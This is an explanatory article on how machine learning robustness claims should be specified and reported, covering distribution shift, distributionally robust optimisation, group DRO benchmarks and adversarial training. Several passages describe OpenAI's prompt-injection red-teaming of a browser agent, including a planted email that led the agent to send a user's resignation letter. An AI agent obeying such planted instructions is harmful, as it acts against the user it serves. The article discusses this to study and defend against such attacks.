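# Reporting machine learning robustness: the training methods, the measurements and what developers should disclose

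## What a robustness claim has to say

In machine learning, robustness is a trained system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Researchers study it because models that do well in testing often do worse in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives the example of a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at spotting diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light. Developers who want to reassure buyers or regulators about such failures describe their products as robust, and often name a training method.

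A typical sentence in a product document would be "The model is robust and was adversarially trained." Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. From this sentence, a reader can't tell which alterations the developer used, how often the model failed on them before and after training, or whether "the model" is the whole product or one component.

Real announcements can be much fuller and still leave most of this open. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company announced a "newly adversarially trained model and strengthened surrounding safeguards" for its browser agent, software that reads web pages and clicks and types on a user's behalf. The post explains the method at length. OpenAI trained a language model by trial and error to write malicious instructions, let it rehearse each one against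 a simulation of the agent, and then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. It gives no rate at which attacks succeed, before the update or after it. (Nor does OpenAI pretend to have closed the matter: it calls such attacks "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".)

### The parts of the claim

In ordinary speech a coffee machine can simply be robust. Freiesleben and Grote argue that this way of talking is no use for machine learning, because nobody can check the claim until somebody has specified what has to stay stable and what may vary. Their definition has four parts:

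- the *target*, which has to stay stable, usually the model's performance in use;
- the *modifier*, which changes, usually the data that reach the model;
- the *domain*, the range of changes under consideration;
- the *tolerance*, the amount by which the target may move.

They also write the definition as a formula. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust if

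for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

"do(M = m)" means setting the modifier to m, and d measures how much the target changes as a result. Because the definition includes the words "for every", a model that keeps its performance on average across ten hospitals but loses most of it at one is not robust over those ten.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reduce the scheme to two parts: robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. They are writing about the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metric or threshold. "Of what" matters because two developers who both promise stable "performance" may be promising different things. A filter that picks safe videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also rejects good videos. An operator of a shoplifting detector may prefer false alarms to missed thieves.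 Tamponi and colleagues reject phrases like "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague about "to what", since a model can handle many sources of data within its own field and fail entirely outside it.

Neither scheme puts much weight on which system a claim is about. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) require a claim to identify whether it covers the trained model or the larger system of services, software and infrastructure around it. The distinction matters because the two can change at once. In the Atlas update, OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so an improvement in the product would not by itself be evidence about the model. Together, these parts give a useful definition of a "robustness claim" as a statement that a named system keeps a stated level of performance under stated changes or attacks.

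Setting a tolerance also requires deciding whether to limit the change from a baseline or set a minimum level of performance, a choice the literature tends to overlook. Freiesleben and Grote measure change from a baseline. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, set a level below which performance must not fall, and Owotogbe and colleagues give a minimum accuracy as their example. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 94% to 86% passes a test that allows a loss of ten percentage points but fails one that requires 90%. A classifier that drops from 60% to 59% is stable but may be too inaccurate to be useful.

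### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Most of the systems in question learn from examples with known answers, such as an image of tissue and a pathologist's verdict on it. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is larger the worse the error, and training adjusts the model to bring those numbers down. In ordinary training the quantity to minimise is the average over the n training examples,

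(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for the input xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer and L is the loss. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The "risk" is the expected loss over all the data the model could meet, and the average over a sample stands in for it. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out the assumption that licenses the substitution: the training examples and the later ones come independently from the same distribution, that is, from the same source with the same frequencies of everything.

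A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will work on new examples, because the model can fit the peculiarities of the examples it was trained on. Developers therefore hold back a validation set to choose settings and a test set to estimate the finished model's error. Both are normally random samples of the original data, so a good test score is evidence that the model copes with new examples of the same kind. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat this ability as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

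Distribution shift occurs when the data in use differ from the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, distinguishes two forms. In *domain generalisation*, the data come from sources that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new wildlife camera. In *subpopulation shift*, the sources are familiar but their proportions change, so a group that made up a small part of the training data may make up most of the cases in use. The appropriate score depends on the type of shift. Koh and colleagues typically use average accuracy on the new sources for domain generalisation, and they use accuracy on the worst-off group for subpopulation shift.

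### Natural changes and deliberate ones

Snow on traffic signs, a different scanner, an older group of patients and a virus that has mutated since the training data was collected are natural changes, which nobody makes in order to defeat a classifier. A developer can study them by collecting a representative sample of the new conditions and measuring performance on it.

An attacker chooses deliberate changes to make the model fail. Faint noise, invisible to a doctor, can lead a model to label a harmless mole as malignant. The change can also be visible, such as sunglasses worn to fool a face detector. For a browser agent, it can be a paragraph of text. OpenAI describes a test in which its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter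 of resignation. Average performance under random disturbances is a poor guide to how a model handles deliberate changes, because an attacker needs only one change that works. If one change in ten thousand breaks the model, random testing will probably miss it.

A claim about attacks needs a threat model, meaning assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the resignation case, the attacker wants the agent to send a letter and can put text where the agent will read it. The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. OpenAI's internal attacker could read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders, and could rehearse an attack before committing to it. Resistance to that attacker would be stronger evidence of robustness than resistance to an outsider with one try.

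Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images to show how differently "robust" can be used. One team tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams reported the same metric, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. A reader who saw only the word "robust" and the score could easily confuse the two results, but neither is evidence for the other. More generally, Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence under one type of change does not establish robustness under another.

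Some changes in the data fall between deliberate attacks and natural shifts. Freiesleben and Grote discuss borrowers who learn what a credit model rewards and make small transactions to raise their scores. They are not attackers in the usual sense, but they change the data on purpose. If people have reason to game a model, its developer should name that behaviour in the robustness claim.

### Method, test result and forecast

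Robustness reports tend to conflate three claims: that the developer used a certain method, that the system obtained a certain test result, and that the deployed system will be robust. Freiesleben and Grote, and later Owotogbe and colleagues, insist on separating techniques that improve robustness from tests that assess it. The claim about deployment goes beyond both, because it is a prediction.

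One of the WILDS datasets shows all the gaps. It holds 455,954 image patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue at five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used a fourth (A in the table) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept a fifth (B) for the final test. They compared ERM with group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation that minimises the highest loss among the training hospitals instead of the average loss. They ran each method ten times from different random starting points. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reruns the ERM baseline.

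| Training | Accuracy at training hospitals | New hospital A | New hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Koh and colleagues) | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO (Koh and colleagues) | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| ERM (*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*) | 96.6% | 78.7% | 67.3% |

A developer could truthfully describe the group DRO model as "trained with distributionally robust optimisation", but that doesn't establish that the model beats ordinary training at new hospitals. Group DRO is 0.6 points ahead at hospital A and 1.9 points behind at hospital B, where results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about seven points) that the difference isn't evidence for either method. These results are not enough to judge group DRO, because its inventors meant it for changes in the proportions of known groups, and Koh and colleagues tried it on unseen hospitals for completeness.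 But a reader can't tell from "trained with DRO" whether the method suited the shift.

Suppose the developer had test data only from hospital A. It could honestly report 85.5% accuracy at a hospital absent from the training data, which would be a better result than many reports contain. But that result would not show that errors rise from about one patch in seven at hospital A to nearly one in three at hospital B. Koh and colleagues conclude that even a test at one new hospital may not be enough.

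Harder slides do not seem to explain most of the low accuracy at hospital B. When Koh and colleagues moved one of B's ten slides into the training data, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. But they had picked B because its patches looked the most unusual, so its figure does not represent a typical new hospital. The figure for A is probably too high, because they stopped training where accuracy at A was highest. The re-run chose its stopping point using only the training hospitals, and its accuracy at A was about six points lower. It also trained for up to twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

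These networks are small by present standards. Pathologists now have foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on big collections of slides for others to adapt. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve of them and found them consistently more robust than the older kind of network, with little further gain from the largest sizes. But *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance still often degrades when a classifier trained on one hospital's data moves to another, though its fine-tuning method reduces this drop. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 foundation models in which none was fully robust to differences between medical centres.

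Some recent progress also concerns a different target. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses an index of how far biology, as opposed to the hospital of origin, shapes a model's internal representation of a slide. It reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 on this index for every model it covers, although on one dataset a companion measure of how well the tissue classes separate fell for every model by a comparatively small amount. The gains show that the representations are more robust to the hospital of origin, but they don't yet measure how often the models would support a correct diagnosis at another hospital.

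### The sentence rewritten

With the parts in place, "The model is robust and was adversarially trained" can become a claim that someone could show to be false. For a browser agent it might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> Version 4 of the agent, with its input filter switched on, carries out the attacker's instruction in at most 2% of 500 test tasks. The attacker can place text in any email or web page the agent reads, cannot see the agent's reasoning, and has ten attempts at each task. The agent fails a task if any attempt succeeds. With no attack, the agent completes at least 90% of the same tasks.

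The claim needs its last sentence because an agent that refused every request would pass the rest of the test perfectly. The claim no longer mentions the training method, which belongs in a separate sentence: "We trained version 4 on attacks that had succeeded against version 3." To show that the method made the difference, the developer has to run the same test on version 3, and the two versions must not differ in any other way.

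A developer who forecasts that the 2% will hold for customers also has to give separate reasons for thinking that the customers' attackers will resemble the one in the test. The test covers emails and web pages, but OpenAI's own list of places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions also includes calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts. A real attacker may also make more than ten attempts.

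## Distributionally robust optimisation: what it optimises and what it achieves

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average that ordinary training minimises with a worst case. The developer first chooses an uncertainty set, a collection of data distributions that the model might meet in use. Training then searches for the model with the lowest expected loss on whichever of those distributions is worst for it:

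min over θ of ( max over Q in U of E_Q[L(f_θ(x), y)] )

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, U for the uncertainty set, and E_Q for the average over data from the distribution Q. If U contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ERM. If U is very large, the developer gives up accuracy to prepare for data that will never occur. A reader who doesn't know U therefore knows very little about what the training optimised.

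### Four uncertainty sets

The best-studied sets contain reweightings of the training data. Imagine an opponent who gives each training example i a weight rᵢ of zero or more, with an average weight of 1. An example with weight 3 counts as if it turned up three times as often. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the limit on this opponent as

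(1/n) Σ f(rᵢ) ≤ δ

where δ is the radius of the set and f is a convex function, with f(1) = 0, that makes uneven weights costly. With f(r) = (r − 1)², which gives the Pearson divergence, the radius caps the average squared distance of the weights from 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(r) = r log r instead.

A developer can also train on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, training minimises the average loss on the 50 examples that the model currently handles worst. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is useful because it covers groups that nobody has labelled. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a group making up at least α of the data cannot have a higher average loss than the CVaR, so the developer only needs to estimate the smallest group's size.

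Reweighting and CVaR only change how much the existing training examples count. If no training photograph shows a blond man in glasses, no choice of weights will produce one. For this reason Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use a Wasserstein ball, which contains the distributions that the opponent can reach by moving examples a limited distance. These can include inputs that never occurred in training. The developer has to decide what counts as distance: it could be the difference between two images' pixels, or between the network's internal representations of them. (Some versions of this kind of DRO amount to adversarial training.)

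Group DRO uses mixtures of predefined groups, such as hospitals or combinations of a label and a background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the opponent mix the groups in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The objective simplifies to

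min over θ of ( max over groups g of the average loss in g )

### Two models under different sets

Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, and a developer has to choose between two models. The error rates in the first two rows of the table are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the large group | 2% | 6% |
| Error in the small group | 40% | 12% |
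| Average error (ERM) | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Error in the worst group (group DRO) | 40% | 12% |
| Error on the worst 5% of examples (CVaR) | 78% | 100% |
| Error under the worst weights on single examples, Pearson radius 0.5 | 17.6% | 23.5% |
| Error under the worst weights on whole groups, Pearson radius 0.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |

A developer choosing by ERM score would pick model 1, which scores 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, while one choosing by group DRO score would pick model 2. Model 2 makes fewer errors overall only if the small group supplies more than 12.5% of the cases in use.

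Model 1 does better than Model 2 in the CVaR row, even though it fails badly on the small group. Its errors make up 3.9% of all examples and so fill 78% of the worst 5%, while Model 2's errors make up 6.3% and fill the worst 5% completely. This calculation doesn't depend on which group the errors fall in. The same is true when the opponent can put weights on single examples, because the opponent raises the weight of every error, whichever group it is in.

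### The objection to reweighting single examples

Hu and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table is general. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the worst-case error rate within a divergence ball depends only on the error rate on the training distribution, and rises with it until the worst case reaches 100%. The classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, whatever the ball's radius.

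Developers train on smooth substitutes for the error count, such as the cross-entropy loss, because the count itself changes in jumps and is too hard to optimise directly. Hu and colleagues have two further results for these substitutes. First, in an idealised case where the true training distribution is known and the model can take any form, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. Second, with finite data and an ordinary model that has a single numerical output, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ERM can settle, provided ERM uses a "steeper" loss. A steeper loss multiplies each example's effect on training by a factor that grows with how wrong the model is about that example.

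ERM with a steeper loss can produce a different classifier from ERM with the usual loss, so it is a little too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that this work shows divergence-based DRO returns the ERM classifier. However, the theory gives no reason to expect the different classifier to do better under distribution shift, and it does give a reason to expect more sensitivity to outliers. The argument applies only to classification. In regression, developers often test with the same loss they train on, so the steeper loss may bring real robustness.

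Hu and colleagues answer their own objection by restricting the opponent: all examples in a class, or in a sub-category of a class, must share one weight. This yields an early form of group DRO with a finite radius. They tested it with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a radius of 0.5 and averaging over 50 random splits. On the *adult* dataset, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and DRO on single examples had 15.4%. Under the worst shift in class proportions, both rose to 30.4%. DRO with one weight per class had a worst-case error of only 19.1%, but its ordinary error was higher, at 18.7%. On *satimage*, it didn't improve on ERM, with a worst-case error of 39.6% compared with 39.5%.

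### Outliers and groups that are hard to predict

All these methods treat a high loss as a sign that the model has neglected something. But a high loss can also result from a wrong label, or from a patient's tests revealing little about the diagnosis.

Zhai and colleagues studied how outliers affect DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network with ERM, with CVaR and with a chi-squared version of DRO. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM, on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time taking the 200 that an ERM model fitted worst. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. This alone doesn't prove that outliers caused the problem, since the removal also takes out correct but difficult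 examples. They got better evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which hardly affected ERM but made both DRO methods much worse again.

The remedy proposed by Zhai and colleagues, DORO, ignores the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 100, ε = 5% and α = 20%, DORO ignores five examples and trains on the 19 with the highest losses among the other 95. They report better accuracy and stability than plain DRO on COMPAS and on two larger datasets, one of faces and one of online comments. But the developer has to guess ε, which should be at least the true share of bad examples. Loss alone can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare and correct one, so setting ε too high may remove examples of the people DRO is meant to protect.

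Averaging over a group dilutes the effect of a few bad labels, but a whole group can also be hard to predict. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, consider hospital patients who have had different tests. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.60 that no model could get below 0.55, while another has a loss of 0.40 that a good model could reduce to 0.10. Group DRO gives priority to the first group, where the loss can fall by at most 0.05, over the second, where it could fall by 0.30. Konti and colleagues instead minimise the largest *excess* loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest achievable loss for that group. The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so they estimate it by training separate models for each group and testing them on held-out patients.

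They report reductions of up to 79% in worst-group loss on medical data. That figure is for a full framework that also gives each group its own input network and pulls patients with the same outcome together in a shared representation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of excess loss.

### The group DRO algorithm

To train a group DRO model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for every group and alternate between updating the weights and updating the model. The weights start out equal. Each round has three steps:

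1. Draw a training example, note its group and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e raised to the power (step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.1 and 1.0, the step size is 1, and both weights are updated before rescaling. The weights become 0.5 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.55 and 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.36. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.29 and 0.71. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.14 and 0.86. In a real run, the second group's loss should fall because the model now learns mostly from that group. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would have moved the weights only to 0.48 and 0.52.

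Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof covers only convex losses, which have no false minima, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

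Other parts of the training procedure can weaken the effect of the group weights. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes how this can happen with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. The technique caps each example's influence on each update. Suppose that groups with 95% and 5% of the data have equal weights. To balance them, the algorithm multiplies each example's influence by about 0.53 in the large group and by 10 in the small one, a ratio of 19 to 1. If every example starts with an influence of 1 and the cap is also 1, the cap reduces the influence of each example in the small group from 10 to 1, and the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. A developer could truthfully report using both group DRO and differential privacy even though the cap had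 largely cancelled the group weighting. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing more examples from the groups with high weights, and they report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods.

### Why regularisation mattered

The main evidence for group DRO comes from three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples. Sagawa and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides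 whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the shortcut is to predict a contradiction when words such as "never" and "nobody" appear. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for the text.

They first trained these networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. ERM reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on even the worst group of each dataset. On test data, its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored exactly the same on CelebA and less than a point higher on MultiNLI. (On Waterbirds it reached 76.9%, a clear gain, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.)

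Once a network fits every training example, the loss in every group is close to zero, including the largest group loss, which group DRO minimises. The ERM and group DRO objectives are then both close to their minimum, and the group weights have nothing left to correct. Poor performance on a group appears only at test time, because a network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

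Regularisation, which is any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training data, changed the result. Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large parameter values at up to 10,000 times the usual strength, and also tried stopping training early. A network under such limits can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM fitted the small groups poorly, reaching only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Worst-group accuracy on test data was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO.

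That gap of 63 points flatters group DRO, since the penalty had pushed ERM well below the 60.0% it reached without it. The fairer comparison lets each method use its own best settings. It also includes upweighting, which draws equally often from each group but never adapts the weights:

| Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
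|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These are the gains of 10 to 40 points that people quote for group DRO, and they came with a loss of one to four points in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group dropped by 15.4 points between training and testing, against 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so that training gives more weight to small groups. With the penalty fixed, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and the quoted Waterbirds figure includes it.

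Upweighting achieves most of the gain on the two image datasets, but Sagawa and colleagues argue that it isn't guaranteed to. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always leads to the DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. On MultiNLI, weighting the groups equally did worse than ERM.

### Rebalancing the data instead

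Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave the simple methods a better chance by trying 50 random combinations of settings for every method on each dataset. They ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments. Some of the comments in the dataset mention groups such as Muslims or women. One of their methods, subsampling, discards data at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

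| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Reweighted groups | Subsampled groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Group DRO has the best average over the four datasets, 80.5% against 78.8% for subsampling, but that lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the differences are within the variation between runs. Subsampling took about a seventh as long as group DRO per pass through the data.

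ERM scores much higher in this comparison than in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, with the same kind of network and the same objective. Its accuracy rises from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 79.7% on CelebA. The wider search over learning rates and batch sizes probably explains the increase, though the two teams' code may differ in other ways. Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it barely changes, at about 10 points in the new comparison and 11 in the old one. When a developer reports a gain from DRO over a lightly tuned baseline, most of that gain may come from the baseline's lack of tuning.

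MultiNLI may differ because only 7% of its training examples contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the data and the model has to learn much more to classify the rest. Subsampling removes the shortcut but keeps only about 9,000 of 206,000 examples. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that losing this data does more harm than the shortcut did, and that group DRO does better because the problem is mild and group DRO can make a small correction. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only one dataset.

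A similar result holds for data from new sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test bed for algorithms that aim to work on sources absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran every combination of dataset, algorithm and selection rule from scratch, and no algorithm beat ERM by a significant margin. Their ERM baseline also outperformed all previously published results. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and careful tuning. They conclude that improvement was hard to achieve on these datasets, not that it is impossible.

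Theory gives little reason to expect group DRO to have an advantage on new sources. Its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups, and a new hospital falls outside that set unless its patients and scanners happen to resemble a mixture of those at the training hospitals. This is consistent with the mixed results of Koh and colleagues on tissue slides.

Group DRO's remaining advantage is therefore fairly narrow. The method suits a developer who knows the groups, has labels for them, expects their proportions to change and can't discard data, especially if the shortcut affects only a small part of the data. In other cases, subsampling takes less compute and is the better method to try first, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend.

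### When the minority group itself changes

Even in its best case, group DRO assumes that each group will look the same in use as it did in training and that only the proportions will change. The assumption is weakest for the smallest group, where a few dozen examples have to represent the whole group. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when it fails by changing the CelebA data so that the blond men in the training set all lacked glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original split to 59.8%. Its average accuracy hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men are about 1% of the data. Progressive data expansion, which had a higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on the original split, fell further, from 91.0% to 56.3%.

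Their alternative is a hierarchical uncertainty set. The opponent can still mix the groups in any proportions, but can also alter each group within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε/√n, where n is the group's size, so smaller groups get larger balls. On the original CelebA data, the ball for blond men is about seven times as wide as the ball for women who aren't blond, the largest group. During training, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of each example slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then applies the group DRO updates to the altered representation. On the glasses test, this method reached 72.1%, 12 points above group DRO but 18 below its own score on the original split.

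Jo and colleagues invented this shift to expose a weakness, so it doesn't show how often such shifts occur. The training set also changed, because it no longer included blond men with glasses. Two other tests gave smaller drops. In a dataset of coloured digits, they rotated the minority group's images by 90 degrees at test time, and group DRO fell from 73.1% to 65.9%, with large variation between runs. On Waterbirds, they trained on waterfowl over land and tested on seabirds over land, and group DRO fell by about two points, from 94.1% to 91.7%. The 94.1% corrects a known labelling mistake in the original data, which counts three species of landbird as waterbirds. Without that correction, the unshifted score is 90.6%, and group DRO seems to improve under the shift.

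### Language models

The MultiNLI and CivilComments results come from BERT, a language model used here only as a classifier that sorts text into a few categories. For models that generate text, Sagawa and colleagues cite Oren and colleagues, who in 2019 used group DRO to prepare a language model for changes in the sources of its text. Sagawa and colleagues note that a generative model, unlike the classifiers, can't drive its training loss to zero, because no model can predict every next word, so it has to divide its capacity among the groups from the start. The failure that made strong regularisation necessary for classifiers needn't arise.

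But the problem Konti and colleagues raise looks more serious for text. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so a method that compares raw losses would give the poetry more weight however well the model had learned it. The classification gains in the tables above are therefore weak evidence of how DRO would affect a chatbot. A developer who trains one with DRO needs to show the effect on that model.

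### Five settings to report

The phrase "trained with DRO" leaves five choices open, and each of them can change the resulting model.

A developer should first describe the uncertainty set, in words that a reader can compare with the distribution shift that the robustness claim covers. For example, "every mixture of our three training hospitals" shows that a fourth hospital is outside the set.

The radius limits how far the opponent can shift the distribution. In the example with two models, a Pearson radius below about 0.12 doesn't let the opponent raise the small group's share above 12.5%, so even DRO over groups would favour model 1. Hu and colleagues show that, for a moderate Pearson radius δ, their group-level worst case equals the average error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error across groups. They suggest setting δ by deciding how much average accuracy to give up for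 evenness across groups. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues use it, has no radius because it allows every mixture of groups. For CVaR the corresponding parameter is α, and DORO also needs ε.

Group labels determine whom group DRO protects, but they don't have to be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced "male" in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM under the same strong penalty. Coarse labels can leave a subgroup unprotected. For CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues merged eight identities into a single attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of them, so lower losses on other comments in the group can hide high losses on comments about one religion.

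Developers should report the strength of the regularisation penalty and the point at which training stopped. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy on average, while subsampling lost 1.5.

The detail that reports most easily omit is the rule for choosing the final model, which may matter more than the training method. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues normally chose the run with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels there. When they chose by average accuracy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM, which uses no group labels in training, scored 73.5% when they used labels only to choose among its runs. The size of the validation groups also matters. Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds validation set equal numbers of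 each type of bird on each background, and they warn that model selection would be noisier if the validation set were as imbalanced as the training data. A developer should therefore state how many validation examples the smallest group had.

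## Adversarial training: what it optimises and what it achieves

Like DRO, adversarial training minimises a worst case. The opponent in group DRO only changes how often each kind of input occurs, but here the opponent alters the inputs themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

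The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the developer assumes an attacker can make to an input x. For images, S usually contains all changes that move each colour value by at most ε, a restriction researchers call an ℓ∞ limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common choice is ε = 8, written 8/255. Most people would not notice a change of that size.

The method became standard partly because rival defences failed. Wong recalls in his lecture notes, *Robust Learning* (2022), that a leading conference accepted nine papers on such defences in 2018, and other researchers had broken seven of them before the event began. He describes adversarial training as the one defence that survived.

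### A linear example

When the model is linear, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds a constant, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the result. The margin is the result multiplied by the right label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε does the most damage by moving all of them the full distance, each in the direction that lowers the margin:

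worst-case margin = margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

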